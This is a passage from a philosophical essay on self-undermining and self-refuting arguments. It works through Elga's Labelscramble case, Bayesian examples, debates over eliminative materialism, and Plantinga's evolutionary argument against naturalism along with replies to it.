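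Pittard is right about the logic. This does not affect the proof itself, and Dogramaci and Schoenfield report that Wallace takes no position on whether its assumptions hold in any particular case. But anyone using the proof against a theory has to argue that these particular records are probably reliable, and a general reluctance to believe in sceptical scenarios is not enough. This is easier when the records are unsurprising, since only very surprising records can overcome a low prior for deception.

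### Labelscramble

In Elga's test case, someone who is fairly sure that a bottle contains only aspirin swallows a pill without reading the label. When they then look at the label, it appears to describe a drug called Labelscramble, which causes hallucinations that replace the text on pill bottles with random drug descriptions. If they have not taken Labelscramble, their eyesight seems reliable, so they should believe the label and conclude that they have taken it. If they have taken it, they did not really read the label, so they seem to have no basis for thinking that they took it. Elga argues that what they should believe depends on what they thought before they looked, and works through three versions of the case.

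In the first version, they were certain that Labelscramble was the only hallucinogen around, that they had swallowed nothing but the pill, that the label was accurate, and that their eyesight was perfect unless they had taken a hallucinogen. So they could not have seemed to see the word "Labelscramble" on the label without having taken the drug. If L is their having taken it and E is their seeming to see the word, then P(E and not-L) = 0. It follows that P(L given E) = 1, so they should be certain that they took Labelscramble.

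They should also be certain that their eyes cannot be trusted with labels, which is where the loop seemed to start. But they can reach this conclusion without trusting their eyes. They rely on the fact that the label looks this way to them, and on their earlier knowledge that it would not look this way unless they had taken the drug. According to Elga, the conclusion seems unstable because people find it odd that a faculty's output could be evidence both that the faculty is faulty and that it happens to be correct this time. The combination is less odd with instruments. If a kitchen thermometer reads 900 degrees in a bowl of soup, people reject the reading and conclude that the thermometer is faulty.

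Certainty is not essential to the result. In the 2024 paper Elga allows that something other than the drug might also have caused a random visual impression. The odds of having taken the drug then rise by a factor of at least

probability of a random impression with the drug ÷ probability of a random impression without it

If the drug always causes random impressions and other causes produce them once in 1,000 cases, the odds rise at least a thousandfold. The chance that random text would describe Labelscramble is tiny, but Elga assumes it is the same whatever made the text random, so it cancels out. The corresponding chance did not cancel in the geologist's case because an intact tape could also have shown 417 if there was no ore.

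The second version is more realistic. Before looking, the person gives a little credence to each of many "fishy" hypotheses, on which the apparent label can't be trusted. The bottle may contain Labelscramble or some other hallucinogen, somebody may have put the wrong label on it, or the person's eyes may be failing without any drug. Suppose these hypotheses start out about equally probable and are about equally likely to make the label look as it does. The label's appearance is far more probable if something fishy is going on than if nothing is, so the person should become confident that something is. But that credence divides almost evenly among the hypotheses. If there are fifty, Labelscramble gets about 2%, which is more than before but still very little.

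So in this version they should doubt that they took Labelscramble, and the doubt is stable. Even someone who has not taken the drug has reason to distrust the label, because such a label is much more likely if something is wrong, even if they cannot say what. The loop depended on the assumption that they had no such reason. Elga (2024) adds that ordinary explanations, such as a mislabelled bottle, will often get most of the credence, and extreme ones, such as a psychotic episode, very little, because the ordinary ones were more probable to begin with.

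The third version adds that random labelling gives each bottle the label of a real drug, with every real drug equally likely, and that text hallucinated because of Labelscramble is a random string of 100 characters, which is nearly always gibberish. If there are 20,000 real drugs, random labelling produces the Labelscramble label one time in 20,000. A hallucination would almost never produce it, because even the 26 letters of the alphabet alone can form more than 10<sup>141</sup> strings of 100 characters. A clear description of Labelscramble is therefore very strong evidence that something suspicious is going on and almost conclusive evidence that the person did not take Labelscramble. A source's description of its own fault can be evidence against that fault if the fault would have made such a coherent description unlikely.

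In all three versions the person ends up with a stable belief, though the beliefs differ greatly. Elga argues that the apparent instability of cosmological theories about Boltzmann brains is an illusion of the same kind. Philosophers more often discuss the reverse of the first version, epistemic circularity, in which someone relies on a source to show that it is reliable. *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) argues, with qualifications, that using a questionable source to assess its own reliability is not especially illegitimate. This fits Elga's results, in which the source's subject matter makes a difference only through the likelihoods.

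### When self-undermining removes support

When a hypothesis casts doubt on the source of its own evidence, the probability it gives to that evidence has two parts:

(chance that the source works × probability of the fact) + (chance that the source has failed × probability that a failed source would produce this record)

The record no longer supports the hypothesis when this sum is no higher than the probability of the record if the hypothesis is false.

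A hypothesis usually undermines its own evidence only if it makes failure of the source very likely, not just possible. On the three-digit tape, a reading of 417 supports H unless the ore scrambles tapes more than about 94.5% of the time. The number of different records a failed source could produce also matters. If the ore scrambles 99% of tapes, the reading counts against H only when at least 25 readings are possible. Rival hypotheses must also be able to explain the record. If K had given a measurement of 417 a probability of 0.005 instead of 0.05, even the three-digit tape would have favoured H by 2 to 1. In the first version of Labelscramble, which is the extreme case, the rival hypothesis could not account for the appearance at all.

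These figures assume that a failed source gives random results. Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish unreliable faculties from anti-reliable ones, which tend to be wrong, and argue in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* that the two call for very different responses. A tape that nearly always showed the wrong number would still carry some information about the right one.

The calculation also needs figures from a source that the hypothesis does not call into question. The geologist has to know how often such ore scrambles tapes, and she could not find out from notes stored on another tape in the same hut. The person with the pill bottle must have had reasons to think there were no other hallucinogens around, and Elga notes that nothing in the case requires those reasons to depend on reading labels. The calculation is often still possible when a hypothesis casts doubt on perception or memory, since,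 as Pittard observes, many sceptical scenarios involve deceptive experiences or memories but leave a person's ability to reason intact. A hypothesis that cast doubt on reasoning itself would be harder to assess in this way, because the assessment relies on reasoning.

The geologist could still test for ore by carrying a new magnetometer up the hill, just as the resident could ask the caretaker about the notice board. Some hypotheses rule out even this kind of check. Maggiani's *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains* reports Kotzen's example of conspirators who manipulate all of a person's evidence, including any evidence of the manipulation. The person could never have an evidence-based reason to believe in the conspiracy. Kotzen argues that the hypothesis could still deserve more than a very low credence if it was reasonable on independent grounds and plausibly explained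 what the person observed.

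## How self-defeat differs from an ordinary objection

Most objections to a hypothesis have nothing to do with self-defeat. Suppose the geologist moves on to a second hill, and her credence that it contains ore is 0.3. The survey team left an instrument there that displays either "ore" or "no ore" and is right nine times in ten, whichever is true. It displays "ore", so her credence rises to about 0.8:

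(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ [(0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.1)] = 0.27 ÷ 0.34 = 0.79

A colleague who doubts that there is any ore could drill a borehole. Suppose he brings up only granite, and that a borehole misses ore of this kind one time in twenty. The result divides her odds by 20, lowering her credence to about 0.16. This is a rebuttal, and it leaves her less confident than she was before she looked at the instrument.

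He could instead open the instrument and find a loose wire that makes the display no better than a coin toss. This undercuts the reading, so her credence goes back to 0.3. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* shows that the same holds whatever credence a person starts with. If the loose wire only reduced the instrument's reliability to 0.7, the geologist's credence would be 0.5. A fault would take her credence below 0.3 only if it made the instrument wrong more often than right, because a display of "ore" would then be evidence against ore.

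### Internal and external criticism

The borehole and the loose wire are both external criticisms. The colleague had to find his premises outside the geologist's hypothesis, and she can dispute them without changing her mind about the ore. She might reply that he drilled in the wrong place, or that the wire came loose after the survey.

Internal criticism takes its key premise from the position being criticized. On the first hill, the geologist could not answer the worry about the tape by saying that the ore was only weakly magnetic, because she had proposed that it was strongly magnetic. She could switch to a hypothesis about weaker ore, but it would explain the high reading less well. Her colleague could use her premise against her even if he thought there was no ore.

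| | Where its premises come from | What it shows if it succeeds | What is left if it fails | Replies open to the defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rebuttal | Facts outside the position | The position is false, or less likely than it seemed | The original support, and sometimes more | Dispute the facts, or find stronger evidence for the position |
| Ordinary undercutter | Facts about the evidence that hold whether or not the position is true | The evidence gives less support than it seemed to, or none | The original support | Show that the source was working, or find other evidence |
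| Self-refutation | The position's content, or the act of asserting it | The position is false, or nobody can assert it truly | A consistent position with whatever support it had | Reword the position, offer it as a proposal, or reject any premise that is not part of it |
| Self-undermining | What the position implies about the source of its own evidence | If the position is true, the evidence is untrustworthy, which may remove its support | The original support | Deny the implication, show that the evidence is still more likely if the position is true, or find evidence from another source |

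Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober discuss the last of these replies, an appeal to independent support, in connection with evolution and naturalism.

An ordinary undercutter also applies regardless of whether a person accepts the position. The wire is loose whether or not there is ore, so the geologist should distrust the instrument even after she stops believing there is ore. On the first hill, she lost her reason to distrust the tape once she stopped believing there was ore, which started the loop in her reasoning.

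This difference also affects her credence. Suppose the wire on the second hill is sound, but ore, if there is any, turns the display into a coin toss. The probability that the display reads "ore" is then 0.5 if there is ore and still only 0.1 if there is none, so that reading raises her credence from 0.3 to 0.68. The loose wire left her credence at 0.3 because it made the display a coin toss whether or not there was ore. With a thousand possible readings instead of two, her credence could easily fall, as it did with the three-digit tape. So a correct charge of self-undermining can be weaker or stronger than an ordinary undercutter.

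Most charges of self-defeat need at least one premise from outside the position they target. The geologist cannot deny that her ore is strongly magnetic, but she could dispute that strongly magnetic ore scrambles tapes, which is a question of physics. Charges about the act of asserting or defending a view also need an outside premise. *Pragmatic Reflexivity* discusses Siegel's objection that anyone who defends relativism has to give it up. The objection works if part of defending a theory is applying standards that are not relative to a time, place or culture. Siegel's side has to argue for that premise, and relativists cannot simply assume it is false.

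### What a failed objection shows

An objection that fails leaves the original support where it was, and sometimes adds to it. Suppose a historian is 0.6 confident that a diary is genuine. She searches it for anachronisms, such as a mention of a railway that had not yet opened. Such a search would turn up an apparent anachronism with probability 0.5 if the diary is a forgery. The probability is 0.1 if it is genuine, since later owners sometimes add notes. She finds none, and her credence rises to 0.73:

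(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ [(0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.5)] = 0.54 ÷ 0.74 = 0.73

If she had found one, her credence would have dropped to 0.23. The two possible credences, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.6, so she could not expect searching to make her more confident.

The increase depends on how good the search was. Suppose she had only glanced at a few pages, with a 0.05 chance of spotting an anachronism in a forgery and a 0.01 chance in a genuine diary. Finding nothing would then have raised her credence to only 0.61. Similarly, if a critic objects to the railway but has misread the date, the diary is no more likely to be genuine than before, unless this critic would probably have found any real anachronism.

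Showing that a position doesn't refute itself adds very little support for it. Nearly all the false theories that people take seriously are consistent, so learning that a theory is consistent hardly makes it more likely to be true.

### Eliminative materialism

A charge of self-defeat can be an ordinary objection if its key premise comes from the critic. The best-known example is the dispute over eliminative materialism, the view that there are no beliefs. Eliminativists start from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want, as when we say that Anna took an umbrella because she believed it would rain. They hold that nothing in the brain comes close to what our concept of belief requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, they regard a statement about someone's beliefs much as we regard a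 fourteenth-century statement that someone was possessed by a demon.

Critics have long replied that nobody could believe this. Their simplest argument is as follows:

1. An eliminativist sincerely says that there are no beliefs.
2. Anyone who sincerely says something believes it.
3. So the eliminativist believes that there are no beliefs.
4. So there is at least one belief, and eliminativism is false.

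"There are no beliefs" does not contradict itself, and it was presumably true before there was any life on Earth. Any fault must therefore lie in asserting it, so the argument depends on step 2. But step 2 is a piece of folk psychology, and eliminativists will reject it because they think everything we now explain by belief, including sincere speech, has some other explanation. They say the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove.

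Eliminativists would even have reason to say the sentence that Moore found absurd. An abstract in PhilArchive's *Citations of Cognitive suicide* describes John Turri's example of an eliminativist, Ellie, who says things like "It is raining but I do not believe that it is raining". Turri thinks this is perfectly reasonable of her.

Nicholas Everitt tried to derive the contradiction from claims that eliminativists accept. Eliminativists hold that mental things would have to be non-physical, since otherwise they could identify beliefs with brain states and would have no reason to eliminate them. Everitt added that eliminativists have beliefs, and concluded that, on their own view, non-physical things exist. Smith replies that eliminativists accept only that if there were mental things, they would be non-physical. This doesn't commit them to the existence of mental things, just as "if there were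 unicorns, they would have horns" doesn't commit anyone to the existence of unicorns.

### The vitalist parody

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), Paul Churchland answers a version of the self-defeat charge that concerns meaning. According to this charge, a statement is just a string of noises unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If eliminativism is true, there are no such states, so the statement of eliminativism is meaningless and therefore not true. Churchland replies that such an argument is no better than the assumptions it adds. This one assumes a theory of meaning that relies on folk psychology, and one could just as well reject that theory.

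Churchland then gives a parody that he credits to the philosopher Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought that a substance called vital spirit made living things different from dead ones. In the parody, someone denies that vital spirit exists. A vitalist replies that if this is true, the speaker has no vital spirit and must be dead, so the denial is meaningless noise and refutes itself.

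Patricia Churchland also used the parody against the neuroscientist John Eccles, who argued that determinism refutes itself. Eccles thought that if determinism were true, a person's argument for it would be an automatic response of the nervous system, which he took to be incompatible with reasoning. Churchland answered that determinism implies only that our reasoning has causes. Smith thinks she misdescribes her opponents, who can accept that free actions have causes, as long as those causes do not make the actions inevitable. But Smith agrees that Eccles assumed what he had to prove.

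As Smith also points out, the parody exposes an undefended premise without showing that arguments of this type are invalid. Let H be eliminativism and A the claim that sincere speech requires belief. Given that eliminativists do speak sincerely, H and A cannot both be true, so a person's credences in them cannot add up to more than 1. Someone who is 95% sure of A can give H a credence of at most 5%, and so has a good reason to reject eliminativism. But the argument is an external objection, because its strength depends on how sure people are of A, and an eliminativist is not sure of A at all. The vitalist's argument, which had the same structure, would have persuaded anyone who was sure that life requires vital spirit, and they would have been wrong because that premise was false.

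In Churchland's version of the story, the person who denied vital spirit was right even though people in the seventeenth century had no real alternative to it. This is a reply to the worry that the comparison is unfair to the critics because we now dismiss the vitalist easily. We can do so because biologists can explain life without vital spirit, whereas nobody has explained sincere speech without belief.

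### Baker's rejoinder

Lynne Rudder Baker, in a chapter called "The Threat of Cognitive Suicide", takes up the eliminativists' promise that neuroscience will supply concepts to replace belief. According to *The Self-Refutation Argument Against Eliminativism* (2006), which itself accepts that the simple argument begs the question, Baker sets three requirements for a replacement account of assertion. The account may not mention the content of anyone's mental states, and it has to:

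- distinguish assertions from other sounds that people make, such as coughs;
- distinguish asserting one thing from asserting another;
- leave room for a difference between speaking sincerely and lying.

These are reasonable requests, since eliminativists assert their view, mean something definite by it and expect others to take it as sincere.

One defender of eliminativism tried to meet the third requirement by appealing to Churchland's later work, in which the brain contains something like maps that fit the world better or worse. Lying would then be asserting something that conflicts with one's own map. *The Self-Refutation Argument Against Eliminativism* objects that if these inner states pick out propositions, they are beliefs under another name, and if they do not, they cannot do what Baker requires. The defender answered that a street map of San Diego can be accurate or inaccurate even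 if it contains no propositions. He added that leeches have internal maps of where something has touched them, and few people would say that leeches have beliefs.

The leech example shows that a state can be accurate without being a belief, but not how a map could explain the difference between asserting that nobody is home and asserting that somebody is. The second requirement therefore still seems to be unmet, but that doesn't make eliminativism contradictory. To show that eliminativism refutes itself, Baker would need to prove that no account without mental content could meet all three requirements.

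Paul Boghossian tried to supply something like this proof by arguing that the reasons for denying that beliefs have content apply equally to sentences. Eliminativists would then have to say that no sentence has conditions under which it is true, while also saying that certain sentences about content are false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey replied that this assumes a theory of meaning based on truth conditions, which many eliminativists reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accepted that eliminativists need a different theory of meaning, but thought that the difficulty of finding one shows only that eliminativism is implausible. *How not to refute eliminative materialism* (Taylor 1994) also rejects Baker's and Boghossian's arguments that the view is incoherent.

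Paul Churchland later conceded more to the critics. *In defence of Churchland-style eliminative materialism* (Tümkaya, 2022) quotes a passage in which he admits that an eliminativist's apparent belief that folk psychology is false conflicts with the claim that there are no beliefs. He takes the conflict as a sign of how large a conceptual change eliminativists propose. Perhaps folk psychology provides no coherent way to deny folk psychology, but a later theory might. If so, people cannot at present state eliminativism properly, which is awkward for its supporters but doesn't make the view false.

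Critics find this evasive. Feser (2009), in *Rosenberg responds to his critics*, complains that eliminativists carefully avoid the word "belief" but always end up using some other concept that brings back the same incoherence. He may be right about the replacements so far, but critics would have to show this again for each new one. Slagle (2020), in *Yes, Eliminative Materialism Is Self‐Defeating*, argues more generally that people cannot argue for eliminativism or even think about it without using the categories it rejects. This doesn't settle the matter, because someone can use a theory's terms without accepting them in order to show that the theory fails, as Mackie did when he supposed that nothing is true in order to prove that something is. Slagle later granted, in *Against 'Against Slagle's Reading'* (2022), that eliminativism avoids self-defeat if it is only a method for doing psychology,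 but added that it is then no threat to folk psychology.

Baker's own idea of self-defeat is closer to Moore's sentence than to a proof of falsity. In a later paper about Thomas Metzinger, who denies that there are selves, Baker calls a theory self-defeating if nobody can coherently accept it. She argues that on Metzinger's view there is no subject who could accept the theory, and that a mental representation cannot accept one. A supporter could reply that the whole information-processing system accepts it. Baker also argues that her experience of being a conscious subject is evidence that she is one, and that it outweighs any scientific evidence to the contrary. This second argument is an ordinary rebuttal and does not depend on the first.

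A critic could instead say that eliminativism undermines itself, because its evidence comes from neuroscientists, who seem to rely on their beliefs about what they have observed. The test is then whether their records would be less likely if eliminativism were true. Eliminativists can say no, because whatever goes on in researchers' heads has let them read their instruments accurately, and only our description of it as belief is mistaken. To show otherwise, the critic would have to argue that only beliefs could make researchers reliable, which eliminativists again deny.

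William Lycan opposes eliminativism but does not rely on the "cognitive suicide" arguments. He also leaves aside two other arguments that he thinks could become powerful defences of folk psychology. One is that we know from introspection that we have beliefs. The other is that we cannot predict or understand what people do without appealing to beliefs. Eliminativists cannot dismiss either argument by pointing out that their view is consistent. They have to explain why introspection misleads us and show that some other theory can predict, for example, what someone will do when she sees dark clouds.

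## Doubts about our faculties: the evolutionary argument against naturalism

Eliminativists can say that researchers' brains track the facts well enough, whatever we call the states inside them. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that people who believe in evolution but not in God are not entitled to assume even this. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, he defines naturalism as the belief that there is no such person as God or anything like God. He argues against combining naturalism with belief in evolution, but has no objection to evolution itself, which he thinks God could have guided.

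Let N be naturalism, and let E be the claim that we and our faculties evolved in the way current biology describes. R is the claim that our cognitive faculties, such as perception, memory and reasoning, are reliable, which means roughly that the great bulk of the beliefs they give us are true. Hendricks and Anderson (2020), in *Does the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism Defeat God's Beliefs?*, quote a statement of the argument from 2011, which runs roughly as follows:

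1. The probability of R given N and E is low.
2. This gives people who believe both N and E, and who realise how low the probability is, a defeater for R.
3. If they can no longer trust their faculties, everything else they believe is defeated too, and that includes N and E.
4. So nobody who sees all this can rationally accept N and E.

Earlier versions of the argument began with the claim that the probability is "low or inscrutable", where inscrutable means that we cannot tell what it is. If the argument works, naturalism undermines itself but may still be true. Plantinga adds that naturalists have no serious alternative to evolution, so even without E, naturalism is irrational. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, reply that if biologists gave up the present theory, naturalists could consistently look for a better one.

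The worry is older than Plantinga. In an 1881 letter, Charles Darwin confessed to a "horrid doubt" about whether we can trust the convictions of a mind that developed from the minds of lower animals. He was probably thinking of religious and philosophical convictions, as Evan Fales and others have pointed out, and *You and me baby ain't nothing but mammals* likewise denies that he meant to cast doubt on our knowledge of nature. A century later, Patricia Churchland wrote that a nervous system's main job is to get the body where it needs to be to survive, and that truth comes last. Readers often compare Plantinga's argument with an earlier one by C. S. Lewis. In *The Self-Defeat of Naturalism*, DePoe argues that the two use different standards of rational thought, and prefers Lewis's.

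### Belief and behaviour

Natural selection acts on what animals do, so it can favour true beliefs only if they make a difference to behaviour. Plantinga asks us to imagine creatures on another planet who form beliefs and reason much as we do, and who evolved without guidance from anyone. There are four ways their beliefs could be related to their behaviour:

- Their beliefs do not cause their behaviour. This is epiphenomenalism.
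- Their beliefs cause their behaviour, but not because of what the beliefs are about. This is semantic epiphenomenalism.
- The content of their beliefs affects their behaviour, but in ways that make them less likely to survive and reproduce.
- The content of their beliefs affects their behaviour in ways that help them.

The second option draws on the view of most naturalists that a belief is a structure in the nervous system. This structure has physical properties, such as how fast its neurons fire, and a content, such as that a tiger is near. The firing moves the creature's legs, and Plantinga thinks it would move them in the same way if the content were different. Similarly, a heavy dictionary can hold a door open whatever its words mean.

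On the first two options, natural selection cannot favor true beliefs over false ones, so Plantinga thinks reliable faculties would be unlikely. He sets the third aside as very improbable. The fourth is the common-sense view, but even here he thinks reliability is less certain than it seems, because behavior depends on desires as well as beliefs.

Plantinga's example is Paul, a prehistoric hominid who meets a hungry tiger. Paul will run if he thinks the tiger is dangerous and wants to live. But he will also run if he would love to be eaten, thinks this tiger is unlikely to do it, and goes off to look for a better one. Or he may take the tiger for a large friendly cat, want to pet it, and believe that the best way to do so is to run away. One strange belief would not make Paul's faculties unreliable, so Plantinga also describes errors that affect everything Paul thinks. If Paul thinks of every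 plant and animal around him as a witch, nearly all his beliefs are false, yet he gets along perfectly well.

Plantinga then combines the first two options into the possibility that content does not affect behaviour. He gives this a probability of 0.7 given N and E, and leaves 0.3 for the common-sense view. He puts the probability of reliable faculties at 0.2 if content makes no difference and 0.9 if it does:

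P(R given N and E) = (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.41

Plantinga calls the idea of an exact calculation laughable and thinks rough estimates are enough. In a note he tries other figures. The probability of R would be 0.44 if the common-sense view that content has an effect made R certain, and 0.55 if content were as likely to have an effect as not. He says such changes make no significant difference, but 0.55 is more than a half, so the claim that R is improbable depends heavily on the guess that content probably has no effect.

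Some materialists reply that the content of a belief is itself a complicated physical property of the brain, so content does cause behaviour. Plantinga answers that this property would be equally useful whether the content was true or false, so any given belief has about a 0.5 chance of being true. Suppose a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs and counts as reliable only if at least three quarters of them are true. Its chance of being reliable is then the chance of getting at least 750 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, which is less than 10<sup>-58</sup>.

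This tiny figure depends on the assumption that the beliefs are independent. A creature that recognizes one tiger will usually recognize the next, and one that mistakes tigers for witches will keep making that mistake. If all 1,000 beliefs were true or false together, each could still have a 0.5 chance of being true, but the chance that at least three quarters of them were true would also be 0.5. Beliefs from a real faculty fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme, and nobody can say where without knowing how the faculty works.

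### Whether selection favours true beliefs

Fitelson and Sober object that selection can only act on traits that some animals have. Zebras run from lions instead of shooting at them because no zebra ever had a machine gun, not because running is more useful. Plantinga shows that we can imagine false beliefs that would save Paul, but he would also have to show that early hominids had such beliefs. Fitelson and Sober see no reason to think they did.

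Fitelson and Sober also question the low estimate of how probable reliable faculties would be under epiphenomenalism. Two things can go together even if neither causes the other. In some human populations, people who resist malaria also tend to be anaemic, because one gene causes both traits. If the same events in the brain produced both beliefs and behaviour, selection for useful behaviour might also improve the beliefs. They conclude that we cannot tell in advance how probable reliable faculties would be in that case.

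Other critics have defended the idea that truth is useful. William Ramsey argued that the best explanation of how animals find food and avoid predators is that they have something like accurate maps. Plantinga replied that this assumes that the content of a belief can affect behaviour, and naturalists have yet to explain how it could. Ruth Millikan has proposed an explanation, but a 2002 collection of essays on Plantinga's argument, with his replies, does not discuss it.

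Plantinga's challenge about content is serious, but the case of Paul adds little to it. A hominid who wanted to pet tigers would need further lucky errors about snakes, cliffs and fire, and it seems far simpler for a brain to represent dangers as dangers. The belief in witches avoids this problem because it is one error that applies to everything. Even so, Paul knows where the tiger is, how big it is and which way it is moving. His beliefs count as mostly false only because each also includes the idea of a witch. This supports Fitelson and Sober's suggestion to divide R into separate claims about how reliable we are on different subjects, since evolution might make us good at locating animals and bad at theology.

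### From low probability to defeat

Even if R is improbable given N and E, naturalists may not have a defeater for R. Plantinga uses analogies to argue that they do. In one of them, you buy a thermometer and then learn that the factory's owner hates modern technology and deliberately makes at least some unreliable instruments. You cannot say how likely yours is to work. It reads 30 degrees Fahrenheit, and you have no other information about the temperature outside. Plantinga thinks you would not believe the reading, and that naturalists should treat their own minds the same way.

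In another of his cases, which Moon discusses at length in *Debunking Morality*, a pill called XX destroys the cognitive reliability of 95% of the people who take it. You learn that you have taken one. You may be among the 5% it doesn't affect, but you no longer seem entitled to assume that your mind is reliable.

A naturalist cannot check her faculties against a second set, the way she could check a thermometer against another one. Plantinga imagines her having them tested at a cognitive-reliability laboratory at MIT. To learn anything from the test, she would have to trust her beliefs that MIT exists, that she has been there and that the scientists said her mind was sound. Any argument she gave for R would have the same problem, since she already has a defeater for each premise and for the inference from them. Plantinga concludes that nothing could defeat this defeater, and quotes Thomas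 Reid's remark that it would be ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

Fitelson and Sober reply that naturalists can consider all their evidence, not just N and E. The probability of drawing the seven of diamonds from a full pack is 1 in 52, but someone who draws it has no reason to think the pack was odd. Similarly, a naturalist with other grounds for R can accept that evolution had an improbable result. Fitelson and Sober point out that Plantinga assumed without argument that naturalists have no other grounds.

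Merricks (2002), in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*, points out that this step cannot follow from a general rule that a belief loses its justification whenever it is improbable given something else you believe, a rule Merricks calls "The Obviously False Claim". If you are dealt five cards, that particular hand was very improbable given almost everything else you know, but you are justified in believing you have it because you can see the cards. So Plantinga needs cases that resemble the naturalist's in more than improbability, and Merricks argues that Plantinga's cases do not. For example, we start with no reason to trust the creatures on the other planet, but we had good reason to trust ourselves before we thought about evolution.

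Merricks instead imagines that he has used a telephone for years without trouble, and then learns that nearly all the phones its maker produces are unreliable. He can reasonably conclude that he was lucky with his. Similarly, it seems that a buyer should distrust a new thermometer of the kind Plantinga describes, but an owner who had found his accurate for ten winters could go on using it.

Plantinga answers that information about the origin of a person's own faculties is special, and the pill example supports him. The phone's owner remembers the phone working, and the news about its maker gives her no reason to doubt that memory. A person who has taken XX cannot rely on a similar memory of her faculties working, because the pill may have damaged it. Naturalism resembles the pill in this respect, because a naturalist's evidence that her faculties have served her well comes from those same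 faculties.

But the probabilities in the two cases come from different sources. Someone could find the 95% figure by observing people who take XX. Plantinga's 0.41 comes from guesses about how the content of beliefs relates to neurons, and most people are more confident that they can see and remember than they are in any such guess. If they find that R, N, E and the low estimate fit together badly, they can reasonably give up the estimate.

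The argument is weaker still if the probability is inscrutable. Lee (2009), in *Does Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism work?*, argues that finding it inscrutable does not give a naturalist an undefeated defeater if she originally accepted R on grounds other than an estimate of that probability. Fitelson and Sober make a similar point with an example. Many people who know that birds fly have no idea how probable special relativity is given that birds fly, but that gives them no reason to doubt special relativity. The thermometer's owner has reason for doubt because she has no other evidence.

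### What naturalists may take into account

Naturalists have to be careful about what other evidence they use. In an example from Moon, Alexa is fifteen, and few fifteen-year-olds can solve problems in advanced calculus. If you also know that she is a mathematical genius taking courses at MIT, her age gives you no reason to doubt that she can solve them. Plantinga calls a belief like the one about her genius a defeater-deflector, because it prevents a defeater from arising. A defeater-defeater restores a justification that someone has already lost.

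Plantinga denies that a naturalist can use her belief in R as its own deflector. The probability of R given N, E and R is 1, but anyone who had taken XX could make the same argument, and then nobody could ever get a defeater for R. He admits, though, that he has no complete account of which beliefs can serve as deflectors. Moon shows that the order of events can matter. If, before you take the pill, a scientist you trust tells you that you are immune to XX, you never have a reason to doubt your mind. But if you seem to hear the same news two hours after taking it, you cannot be sure that you heard it.

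William Talbott proposed that the coherence of a person's experience could give them reason to trust their faculties. In one of his cases, twenty scientists take XX, knowing that only one of them is immune. Helen, one of the twenty, seems to see the others behaving as if there were pink elephants in the room, while her own memories and perceptions fit together as usual. Talbott thinks she can conclude that she is the immune one. Plantinga, in *It's No Illusion!*, replies that we should ask what we would think of somebody else. If we know that Sam has taken XX and then learn that his experience seems coherent to him, Plantinga thinks we should still put his chance of being reliable at about 5%.

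Whether this is right depends on what usually happens to people who take XX. Suppose that everyone who is immune has experiences that seem coherent, but only one victim in a hundred does. The odds that Sam is reliable then rise from 5:95 to 500:95, a probability of about 84%. If the victims' experiences seem just as coherent to them, the odds do not change. Later in the same reply, Plantinga considers a version of the drug that has this second effect, and he is correct about that version.

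For naturalists, then, the question is how coherent the world would seem to creatures that had evolved unreliable faculties. Paul's world of witches is orderly, so coherence is little evidence against errors of that kind. It is much better evidence against the assumption behind the figure of 10<sup>-58</sup>, that each belief is true or false as if by a coin toss, because a creature with 1,000 such beliefs would keep running into contradictions.

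### Regrouping the possibilities

Katja Grace has a more general objection to the way Plantinga divides up the possibilities. Consider three of them:

- A: naturalism is true and our beliefs are mostly true.
- B: naturalism is true and our beliefs are mostly false.
- C: God exists and our beliefs are mostly true.

Plantinga puts A and B together as naturalism, finds B more probable than A, and concludes that nobody can rationally accept naturalism. Grace sees no obvious reason to group them this way. We could instead put B and C together as the claim that natural selection has not given us true beliefs. If B is more probable than C, this claim defeats itself in the same way, and we have to conclude that natural selection has given us true beliefs.

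Someone who thinks C is much more probable than B can avoid this, but only until we divide C into smaller parts. Suppose her credences are 0.2 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.5 in C, and consider the claim that either B is true, or C is true and a certain die will land on 1. The second possibility has a probability of 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.083. Given this claim, the probability that our beliefs are mostly true is therefore 0.083 ÷ 0.383, or about 22%, which is lower than the 40% that the same credences give for naturalism. But a theist who sees the die land on 1 believes this claim, since it follows from her other beliefs, and it would be absurd to tell her that she now has to doubt everything. Grace concludes that probabilistic arguments of this form cannot work in general.

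Plantinga could reply that only beliefs about where our faculties came from can count against those faculties, and that a claim about a die is not about their origin. Grace considers a similar restriction, based on naturalism being a cause of our beliefs, and thinks it would be arbitrary and possible to get around.

The objection cannot show that every argument of this kind fails, because we could regroup the possibilities about XX in the same way, and people who have taken the pill should still worry. It does show that we cannot draw a conclusion from a low probability given one of a person's beliefs until we know what else the person has to go on. The theist sees the die and still has all her reasons for believing in God, so she has more to go on than the fact that one of two things is true. Naturalists also know more than N and E, so we return to the question of what they may take into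 account.

### How far the doubt spreads

Plantinga says that if naturalists have a defeater for R, they have one for every belief. But R is only the claim that the great bulk of our beliefs are true. Fitelson and Sober point out that someone could have reason to doubt that 90% of her beliefs are true without having reason to doubt that at least half of them are. Plantinga would have to defeat even the claim that a reasonable minority of our beliefs are true. Lee also argues that a defeater for R is not automatically a defeater for every other belief.

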